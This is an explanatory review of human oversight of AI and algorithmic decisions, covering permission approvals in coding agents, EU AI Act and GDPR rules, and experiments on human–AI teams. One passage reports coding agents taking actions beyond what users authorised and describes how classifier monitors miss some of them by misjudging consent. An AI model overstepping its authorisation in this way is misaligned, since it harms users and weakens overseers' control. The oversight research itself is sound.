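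The 75% acceptance rate and the 46% precision come from different scenes, so together they don't show that reviewers accepted many false alarms. The judge flagged 70% of the scenes in the review and 47% of the labelled ones, so the reviewed advertisements probably had more defects. In the labelled set, it flagged 26 of 29 defective scenes and 30 of 91 clean ones. If those rates also held in the review, a 70% flag rate would mean that about 65% of the scenes were defective and about 84% of the flags were right. Reviewers who accepted 75% of the findings would then have been slightly too sceptical. This estimate is rough, because the judge's rates may have differed between the two sets and reviewers could vote on several findings per scene, but it shows that both figures can be true without any automation bias.

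A better comparison used the same 60 advertisements with and without the judge's findings. Reviewers marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes when they saw the findings and in 26% when they didn't. One reviewer who worked under both conditions marked 57% with the findings and 19% without. The findings clearly changed what people reported, but nobody had independently labelled these scenes, so the extra marks could be real defects that people miss without the findings or false alarms that they accepted.

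The same uncertainty affects the 46% figure. The people who labelled those scenes hadn't seen the judge's findings either, and Agarwaal and colleagues suggest that reviewers often miss small defects until somebody points them out. If the labellers missed some too, a few of the judge's apparent false alarms were correct. A fairer standard would come from people with time to compare every detail of each scene with the photographs.

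### What a 97% approval rate can show

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve nearly all of its permission requests. The agent originally asked for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and the company's later article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives 97%.

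If most commands are safe, a high approval rate is to be expected, and like any agreement rate, it doesn't measure whether users are checking the requests or rubber-stamping them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI has replaced some user approvals in Codex, its coding agent, with a second AI agent that reviews risky actions. The second agent approves about 99% of the requests it sees, but that rate doesn't measure how many dangerous ones it misses.

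The rate also excludes actions that nobody was asked to approve. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that users can approve a type of action for a whole session, and Claude Code has similar settings. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Fewer requests could therefore mean less oversight, even if people read the remaining ones more carefully.

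To find out whether people were checking permission requests, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. People stopped only six that the classifier had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

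This is much stronger evidence of rubber-stamping than the approval rate, but it probably exaggerates how careless users are with their own work. The testers worked in a test environment, where a destructive command would have done them no harm. Anthropic also published the results to support making the classifier the default. Its comparison of real sessions also favored the classifier, with serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But it covered only sessions that a safety system had already flagged, and the users had chosen their own settings, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

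### Danger and consent

Deciding whether a command is dangerous is mostly prediction, but it is harder for a machine to tell whether the user wants it anyway, because the same deletion can be a disaster or exactly what the user asked for. In an earlier test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, the classifier let 17% through. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't necessarily authorise overwriting the project's history.

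The user can settle such a question by saying what they meant. Their answer provides context about their intentions and may also involve a value, such as how much risk they will accept to finish sooner. But they can contribute this only if they notice what they are approving, and a long series of routine requests makes that less likely.

Users intervene much more often when they review a plan for the whole task. Claude Code can present a plan before it starts, and Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The higher rejection rate alone doesn't show that users catch more dangerous actions by reviewing plans. Many of these rejections are probably decisions about what to build, since a user may reject a sound plan because they want a different feature or a simpler design.

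People may also supervise differently as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an analysis in which experienced users more often let the agent act without approving each action, but also interrupted it more often. Users can therefore approve fewer actions manually while supervising more actively. To learn whether those interruptions prevent harm, researchers could plant dangerous actions in long sessions and count how many users stop them in time.

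## Laws that require a human reviewer

The law may require a human reviewer when software helps decide whether someone gets a job, a loan or a place in hospital. The European Union has two main laws of this kind. The AI Act sets rules for human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts important decisions that software makes on its own.

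### Human oversight in the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the AI Act's main rule on oversight. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them, with the aim of reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
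- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output in any particular case
- stop the system safely.

The rule on the European Commission's *Article 26* page requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

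Article 14 mentions automation bias but not automation neglect, although the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment gave the AI too little weight. Knowing about the risk of over-reliance also does little to prevent it. The physicians in Pakistan who had received AI training still did much worse when the advice contained errors. Reviewers who skip checks because they have too many cases may already know the risk.

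Neither article explicitly requires anyone to measure how many errors the reviewers catch. A regulator could argue that the word "effectively" implies such a test. The Act also requires the Commission to publish guidelines on applying both articles, and these could specify one.

For software that identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, Article 14 requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Suppose each of them wrongly approves 40% of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both approve only 16%. If the same resemblance fools both of them every time, they still approve 40%, so the benefit of the second person depends on how independent the two checks are. The rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats the second check as disproportionate.

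### A later start date

Articles 14 and 26 don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring. Six days before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The regulation attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

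Many systems will stay outside the rules for longer, because a system put on the market before the relevant date is covered only once its design changes significantly. A company could keep using a hiring tool first sold in November 2027 without meeting Article 14, as long as the tool's design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

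### When a credit score is itself a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

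The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a related problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates credit scores and sends them to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions.

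The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In its reasoning, Article 22 applies when three conditions are met:

1. There is a decision. The court read this word broadly enough to include a probability that someone will repay.
2. The decision rests solely on automated processing. Software alone produced SCHUFA's score.
3. The decision has a legal or similarly significant effect. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

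The CJEU was concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, OQ couldn't use the GDPR to get an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, and the bank generally wouldn't have the information to give her one. Under the ruling, such scoring is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies, whether or not the person affected complains.

Article 22 therefore still covers a score that largely determines the result, even if a bank employee makes the final decision. But the court did not say how much human review would be enough, and its evidence of strong reliance was close to a measure of how often decisions matched the score. Loan officers may be copying the score, or they may be reading the files and finding the same unpaid debts that lowered it. To tell which, an auditor would have to see what officers do when the score changes and the file stays the same, as happened by accident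 in Allegheny County. A lender could also make itself look independent by overriding more scores, whether or not this improved its decisions.

The European Commission has proposed that Article 22 should no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), from March, reports that a draft compromise among EU governments appeared to drop this change.

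### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, examined whether reviewers can do what such rules require. Its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) lists twelve common but mistaken assumptions. Two are about the technology (one is that a system will hand unusual cases to a person), seven are about how people and software interact, and three are about the reviewers themselves.

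One of these assumptions is that a decision isn't automated if a person supervises the system. The TechDispatch instead recommends treating a system as if it were deciding alone when reviewers rely heavily on its recommendations. This is close to the reasoning in the SCHUFA ruling, but the TechDispatch's recommendation covers software within a single organisation as well as scores from an outside company.

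Explanations do not always improve oversight. In an experiment, 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants made less accurate choices when they were given wrong recommendations with limited but easily understood explanations. An explanation is most useful when the reviewer has something to check it against, as the loan experiments also found.

The idea that people contribute values depends most on the assumption about reviewers' intentions. The TechDispatch describes a study of 1,400 hiring and lending professionals by the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Some saw recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system without that design. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. When a law relies on reviewers to protect fundamental rights, they may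 therefore apply their employer's priorities instead.

Employers can also make a proper check nearly impossible. From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices when the two didn't match. Employees were supposed to review the notices and had the authority to stop wrong ones, but many processed them without review because managers had set targets that rewarded them for the number issued.

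### Override rates in public services

Spanish police use an algorithm called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. According to the TechDispatch, an external audit found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The TechDispatch acknowledges that the high rate may reflect trust in the tool, but questions whether the officers were exercising their own judgment.

An agreement rate like this one isn't enough to answer that question or to tell whether the overrides were correct. Checking the overrides is hard because if police protect a woman with a high score and nobody attacks her, the score may have been too high or the protection may have worked. An auditor would also need to know whether officers mostly raised or lowered the risk level, because wrongly raising it and wrongly lowering it have very different consequences.

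In Poland, employment offices used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers could override the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. A low override rate under these conditions would mostly reflect what managers allowed. It wouldn't show whether advisers thought the categories were right, or whether their changes would have helped anyone find work.

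An employment office could estimate how often advisers silently disagree with the algorithm by having them classify a random sample of people before seeing its category. To find out whether the advisers or the algorithm was right, the office would still need to track outcomes for people who received different kinds of support.

### The case against relying on reviewers

In 2022 Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight and argued that they share two flaws. First, people can't do what the policies expect of them. They have trouble telling good outputs from bad ones, so they accept some errors and introduce others. Second, requiring oversight can help a government justify a flawed system.

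The second flaw, which follows from the first, is that a promise of human review can help get faulty software approved. Suppose a benefits agency wants to use software that often misclassifies disabled people. When critics object, the agency promises that a caseworker will review every decision, and that may be enough to win approval. If the caseworkers then miss most of the errors, disabled people are little better protected, but the agency has its software and can blame the caseworkers when something goes wrong.

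Evidence from other fields only partly supports the first claim. Most of the bail judges who overrode an algorithm did worse than it would have, but Allegheny's hotline workers responded to information that faulty scores did not reflect, and radiologists working with an AI made fewer errors on lung clots than radiologists or the AI alone. People can sometimes do the job, so it is wrong to base a law on the assumption that they always can or never can.

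The claim about legitimacy depends on what would have happened without the reviewer. The promise of review did harm if the agency would otherwise have abandoned the software, but if the agency would have used it anyway, even a mediocre reviewer might prevent some mistakes. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* indirectly supports Green's concern. It reports strong evidence that people are more willing to accept AI when a human is involved, but only limited evidence that oversight reduces the risks. Adding a reviewer would therefore make it easier to win approval for a flawed system, though the article doesn't show how often governments have done this.

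Green proposes moving the main check from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Citing Green, the TechDispatch also recommends public evaluation and approval before deployment, but as an addition to human oversight. It also argues that governments should ban systems that violate fundamental rights, whether or not a person reviews the output.

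### Testing and supporting reviewers

The best reply to Green is that poor oversight often results from poor working conditions, which organisations can change. In-Mind calls the AI Act's approach "empirically naïve", but still argues that oversight can be useful if an organisation first decides what the oversight is for. A reviewer who looks for errors needs different tools from one who hears appeals.

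Some X-ray machines used in airport-style security screening insert realistic images of fake threats at unpredictable times, then tell screeners whether they spotted them. This keeps screeners alert and produces a record of how many threats they miss. A benefits office could test its caseworkers the same way by adding some wrong recommendations to their queues, provided that it corrected those recommendations before they affected anyone. Anthropic used the same method in its test with planted dangerous commands.

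Such a test also has to count the correct recommendations that reviewers reverse, since someone who rejects everything would catch every planted error. Testers can plant only the errors they have thought of, so the test can't fully measure how well people detect unexpected faults. Allegheny's missing records were useful evidence partly because nobody had planned them.

The TechDispatch also recommends training reviewers with examples of the system's failures, giving them enough time, and making sure they don't fear punishment for overriding the system. It suggests that auditors check whether reviewers should record their own decision before seeing the software's. Judging by Pesapane's mammography figures, recording a decision first offers little protection against wrong advice, but it would give auditors the unaided decisions they need to detect rubber-stamping.

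Proper human review costs money, and many organisations adopt predictive software to save staff time. A caseworker who has to approve 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. Allowing ten minutes per decision would require more than eight times as many caseworkers, which may cost an agency more than the software saves.

This reply is compatible with Green's proposal, because tests of reviewers could supply the evidence Green wants. The two differ mainly over what should happen before that evidence exists. Green's proposal would bar an agency from using the system until the agency had shown that oversight works. Article 14 requires a design that makes effective oversight possible, but doesn't expressly require proof that the people assigned to oversee the system do so effectively.

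### A hearing and an explanation

A reviewer may be worth having even if they never change a decision. In-Mind reports that people often expect a human to consider their circumstances, explain the result, listen to an objection and take responsibility. A person who is refused a loan may accept the decision more readily after talking with the person who made it, and may learn how to qualify next time.

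These benefits depend on what the reviewer can explain and change. In OQ's case, a bank employee could have listened to her but probably couldn't have explained the score, because SCHUFA had kept the details secret. A hearing also needs someone with the power to change the result, because an employee without it could only pass on OQ's complaint. If she could show that a debt on her record belonged to somebody else, an employee with that power could use this contextual information to correct the prediction.

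A company could therefore test whether its hearings are real by checking how often decisions change when people bring new and relevant facts. If decisions almost never change even then, people can talk to the company but have no real way to contest its decisions.

### Customers who trusted a banker

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, tested whether customers respond differently to advice when a person has the final say over it. They worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting its customers invest in personal loans. The researchers trained a model to give investment advice, and bankers saw its advice before deciding what to recommend. The bankers changed the advice significantly, but its average quality stayed about the same.

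In the second stage, the researchers approached customers visiting the bank and gave them money to invest. Each customer made a first choice, received advice and then made a final choice. The researchers randomly assigned customers to one of three groups:

- One group received the model's advice, labelled as coming from AI.
- Another received the bankers' version, labelled as coming from a banker working with AI.
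- The third also received the bankers' version, but the label mentioned only the banker.

Customers followed the advice more closely when they knew a banker had worked with the AI than when it came from AI alone. The difference was larger for riskier investments. Mentioning both the banker and the AI made no significant difference compared with mentioning the banker alone, which suggests that customers weren't following the advice because they believed people and AI give better advice together. A further online experiment pointed to emotional trust in the source as the main reason.

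However, the advice differed between the two main groups because the bankers had changed its content. Customers may have found the bankers' version easier to follow, even though it was no better on average. A cleaner test would have given customers this version without mentioning the bankers, but Yang and colleagues decided that hiding the bankers' role could be unethical.

Customers ended up with more money when a banker was involved because the advice was good and they followed it more closely. The same trust could hurt them if the advice were bad. Suppose a banker's involvement raises the share of customers who follow a piece of advice from 50% to 60%. If the advice earns a customer €10 more than their own choice, the banker's involvement leaves the average customer €1 better off, and if it earns €10 less, €1 worse off. This is Green's concern on a small scale, since a person who doesn't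 improve a system can still make others more willing to rely on it.

### Taking the blame

Holding someone responsible can also be unfair to that person. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when a system they could barely control fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the operator protects the technology's reputation.

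The problem is worst when a person has to take over suddenly. In 2009, ice on the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 caused the autopilot to disconnect. The pilots became confused, failed to recover from a stall and crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. They hadn't had adequate training in flying the plane manually under those conditions, so "pilot error" alone doesn't explain the crash. Elish argues that people are bad at this kind of last-minute rescue, so a system that depends on it is badly designed.

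Operators can still share the blame. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was reportedly watching a television show. Investigators found that she was too distracted to react in time and that Uber hadn't done enough to make sure its drivers paid attention. She shared the blame because she could have watched the road. But Uber relied on its drivers to stay alert through long periods when the car needed no help, and it could have predicted that some wouldn't.

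People can also shift blame onto a tool, as when a judge follows a risk tool's recommendation partly to avoid being blamed for a bad release. In both cases, the person's formal responsibility is a poor guide to how much control they had. The TechDispatch therefore recommends that investigators look beyond the individual to the number of alerts, the procedures and the design of the controls.

Article 26 could help with this once it applies, because it requires the organisation to choose competent reviewers and give them training, authority and support. If a reviewer approves a harmful decision, investigators could ask how long they had to check it, what information they could see and what had happened to colleagues who overrode the system. The organisation would then also be accountable if it had set the reviewer a target and allowed only 72 seconds for the check.

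## Pooled results from experiments on human–AI decisions

A meta-analysis combines many experiments into a weighted average, which reduces the risk of choosing only cases that show human review helping or harming. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Most of the AI systems were older predictive models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, with almost no overlap between the two sets.

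| Performance of people with AI | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Compared with the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Experiments behind the second comparison | 106 | 54 |

The effects are in standard deviations, which measure how much scores vary. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of −0.35 means accuracy is 3.5 points lower.

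The 2026 figures are the better guide to current models, but the negative figure is based on only the 54 of 451 experiments that measured the AI alone. Excluding eight outlying experiments shrinks the loss to −0.20. Smaller experiments tended to report larger gains over people alone, so the +0.53 may be too high. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only samples of 30 papers at each stage.

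*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on AI oversight, notes that the loss in the older analysis disappeared among experiments from 2022–23. The newer analysis shows no sign that the improvement lasted. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found that clinicians with a language model did not always beat the model alone, though they call the evidence highly uncertain.

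### Why the two comparisons give different answers

In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. Using the AI raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but they would have done better if they had always accepted the AI's answer.

People could reach 69% accuracy without recognising any AI errors, by accepting the AI's answer in a random 78% of cases and using their own in the rest. To do better than both the AI alone and people alone, they have to be able to tell, at least sometimes, which answer is right, because mixing answers at random can never beat the more accurate of the two.

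The same researchers also tested people on classifying pictures of birds, using the same design and an equally accurate AI. People scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have chosen well between their own answers and the AI's. If people and the AI make unrelated mistakes, at least one of them is right for about 95% of the birds and 88% of the hotel reviews. On that assumption, people came close to the best possible result with birds but fell far short of it with reviews.

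Across the experiments in the 2024 analysis, human–AI combinations outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Automation neglect, the tendency to give one's own opinion too much weight relative to the AI's, could also explain part of the pattern. People made the final decision in more than 95% of these systems, and automation neglect does little harm when they are better than the AI but a lot when they are worse.

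The lung-clot results from three centres and the US trial of GPT-4 fit this pattern. The microloan evaluators who improved on a very accurate algorithm are an exception. If the pattern holds, this kind of gain will become rarer as models improve, because people will outperform models in fewer tasks.

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) explains that people using an AI can beat both their own average and the AI's without any real cooperation. Suppose half of a company's staff score 60, the other half score 80, and the AI scores 70. If the weaker half copy the AI and the stronger half ignore it, the average rises to 75, above the 70 that the staff and the AI each averaged alone. But no one has scored higher than the better of their own score and the AI's. If the company knew who the weaker half were, it could get the same result by automating their work.

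### Dividing the work

The type of task also mattered. In the 2024 analysis, when the task was to choose from a fixed set of options, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.27). When the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, the combination did better (+0.19). That gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task is statistically significant.

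Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work divides more naturally between a person and an AI than decision-making does, because the person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI. In most decision experiments, the person and the AI each produce a complete answer and the person picks one. Only three of the 106 experiments gave people and the AI separate parts of the task in advance.

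More experiments have since divided the work between people and AI, and in the 2026 analysis these had better results by both comparisons. They may also have differed from the other experiments in ways that matter more, so the finding justifies controlled tests but doesn't prove that dividing the work helps. Explanations had no clear effect in the older analysis but were associated with larger gains over people alone in the newer one.

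### Smaller corrections to larger errors

A reviewer who improves few decisions might still be worth having if they prevent the worst ones. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested this with 292 participants, who predicted how American high-school students had ranked in a mathematics test. For each of 20 students, participants saw a short profile and a recommended prediction from a statistical model or another person. Some had to submit the recommendation as it was, and others could change it.

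Participants who could change the recommendation did so 63% of the time, but their final predictions were off by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 for participants who couldn't change anything. They changed the worst quarter of recommendations slightly less often than the rest (60% of the time, compared with 64%), and by less when they did (9.6 percentiles, compared with 11.3).

Sele and Chugunova conclude that the participants failed as an emergency brake, but the participants had little chance to succeed because they saw the same facts as the model. A large error usually meant that a student had done surprisingly well or badly for someone with that profile, and nothing on the screen would have revealed this. Allegheny's hotline workers, by contrast, could open a family's records and find the history that a faulty score had left out. The experiment is therefore good evidence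 that people can't correct errors they have no means of seeing, but weaker evidence about errors that leave visible signs.

### Habits that form during an experiment

Reviewers in a hospital or court may use the same tool for years, while most experiments are short. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 trials from January 2023 to June 2026. Three quarters took place in a laboratory or used written scenarios, and participants in the median trial made 28 decisions each. Only 51 trials (18.6%) examined whether the algorithm's effect changed as people gained experience with it or persisted after they lost access to it.

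In this rapid review, an AI tool selected the papers and extracted the details, and Wang checked its work. She removed 43 of the 289 papers the tool had included and made 95 corrections to the trial designs it had recorded.

In 46 of the trials, each person worked through a random mixture of assisted and unassisted cases. This design compares people with themselves, but they carry habits from one case to the next. Someone who gets help with half of their cases may never develop the habits of someone who always gets it.

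In an invented example based on Wang and Baiocchi's model, an algorithm is right in 80% of yes-or-no decisions. People working without the algorithm happen to agree with it 70% of the time, whether it is right or wrong, and they agree more often as they get used to seeing its output.

| Situation | Agreement with the algorithm | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 70% | 62% |
| First case with the algorithm | 80% | 68% |
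| Long use, half of cases assisted | 85% | 71% |
| Long use, every case assisted | 90% | 74% |

Late in a mixed trial, researchers would measure a benefit of 9 points, but using the algorithm for every case would bring 12. A mixed trial can also overstate the benefit. If people gradually learn from false alerts to ignore the algorithm, agreement might settle at 75% in the mixed trial and 70% under constant use. The trial would then show a benefit of 3 points, when the long-term benefit of constant use would be zero.

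In this model, growing deference improves decisions because the algorithm is usually right and people can't tell its errors from its correct answers. If people could spot errors at first but later stopped looking, a mixed trial could overstate the benefit. A mixed trial could also overstate it if using the tool made people worse at working without it, as may have happened to the Polish colonoscopy doctors, because the unassisted cases would then be too low a baseline.

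The bail trial in Dane County mixed cases in this way. Wang and Baiocchi write that an earlier analysis found no sign that one case affected the next, but that it may have had too little data to detect such an effect.

Their alternative is to assign some people to have assistance throughout, some to have none, and others to gain or lose it at different times. Researchers could then separate the effect of first seeing the algorithm from the effects of getting used to it and of losing it. But this design needs many more people. In one simulation where people deferred more to the algorithm over time, the design needed about 175 decision makers to be more accurate overall than a mixed trial if habits were strong, and about 3,700 if they were weak. The median trial in the review had 89.

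### Two scores for the same applicant

Inexperience with the tool is less of a concern in experiments run during real work. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested how admissions officers at a selective US university responded to a score from 1 to 10. Based on past decisions, the score predicted how likely the university was to admit an applicant. Officers used it to decide which applications deserved early attention, and it never admitted or rejected anyone automatically.

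The researchers trained two models in the same way, one on a single year of past applications and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the officers would see. An applicant could therefore get a higher or lower score for no reason related to the application.

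Among applicants with two different scores, officers admitted about 4.4% when they saw the higher one and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Lee and colleagues conclude that officers mostly kept the arbitrary differences between scores from affecting admissions.

That conclusion is too strong. The margin of error allows an effect of up to about 1.1 percentage points, which would raise a 4% chance of admission by more than a quarter. The researchers also report that the effect doesn't vary consistently with the size of the gap between the scores, but their breakdown gives the effect the wrong sign for about half of these applicants. For example, when the first model's score was three steps higher than the second's, officers admitted 5.3% of applicants if they saw the higher score and 1.6% if they saw the lower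 one, but the published table lists this as a negative effect.

With the signs corrected, the figures for gaps of two to six steps imply admission rates of about 4.2% with the higher score and 3.1% with the lower, a difference of 2.7 standard errors. But at gaps of one step and five steps, the admission rate was higher with the lower score, and nobody planned this grouping in advance. The result is therefore only a hint that some arbitrary score differences affected admission decisions.

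Lee and colleagues acknowledge that even a true effect of zero would have two possible explanations. Officers may have relied on the score but treated small differences as unimportant, or they may have paid it little attention. In the second case, they would have largely ignored the model's useful information along with its arbitrary variation.

### Experiments with one right answer

Admissions decisions have no agreed right answer, because a university wants several things from its incoming class and people disagree about how much each matters. Lee and colleagues could study admissions officers only because they measured the score's influence on decisions, not their quality. Most experiments on human–AI decisions measure quality, which requires a right answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists the usual measures of how people rely on AI. The most common are accuracy, how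 often people agree with the AI, and how often they switch to its answer.

In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that researchers can call a decision flawed only if participants had enough information to work out the best one, including how the researchers would score each outcome. Of 39 studies that claimed to find flawed decisions, only ten met this standard in at least one condition. In the others, participants may have been trying to achieve something different from what the researchers measured.

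This standard is sensible for testing prediction, but meeting it removes judgment from the experiment because the scoring fixes the decision threshold. If every correct answer earns the same reward, a doctor who considers a missed disease much worse than a false alarm loses points for caution. If researchers don't say how they score answers, they can't tell whether the doctor misread the risk or weighed the errors differently.

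The pooled results therefore provide much evidence about how well people predict outcomes and catch errors, but almost none about the values they contribute to decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They note that a single accuracy figure can hide rare but very serious errors, and suggest measures that account for the severity of each kind of error. That would make the scores more realistic, but the researchers would still decide how severe each kind is.

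A few recent experiments involve values, but they mostly test how AI affects people's values or choices. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), Sadek and Desai had people discuss a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before advising someone who faced it. The models had instructions to help with the reasoning without recommending a decision. Compared with people who read fixed AI-written text, these participants temporarily gave more priority to personal interests such as achievement and power, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. If this also happens at work, a reviewer who discusses a case with a model may not bring fully independent values to the decision.

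Other results suggest that people's values are harder to change. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) reports that a chatbot changed people's views on US defence spending when its framing matched their values, but tended to push their views the other way when it didn't. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity, and neither ChatGPT's advice nor another person's changed their decisions. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes a way to separate whether an AI gives the right recommendation from whether it cites the right value as the reason, by varying the two independently.

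None of these experiments tests whether reviewers improve a model's decisions by judging well how much each outcome matters to the person affected. To test that, researchers could show reviewers pairs of patients with the same predicted risk but different priorities, and count how often the reviewers' decisions matched what each patient wanted. They could also give a model the same notes about each patient and compare its decisions with the reviewers'.
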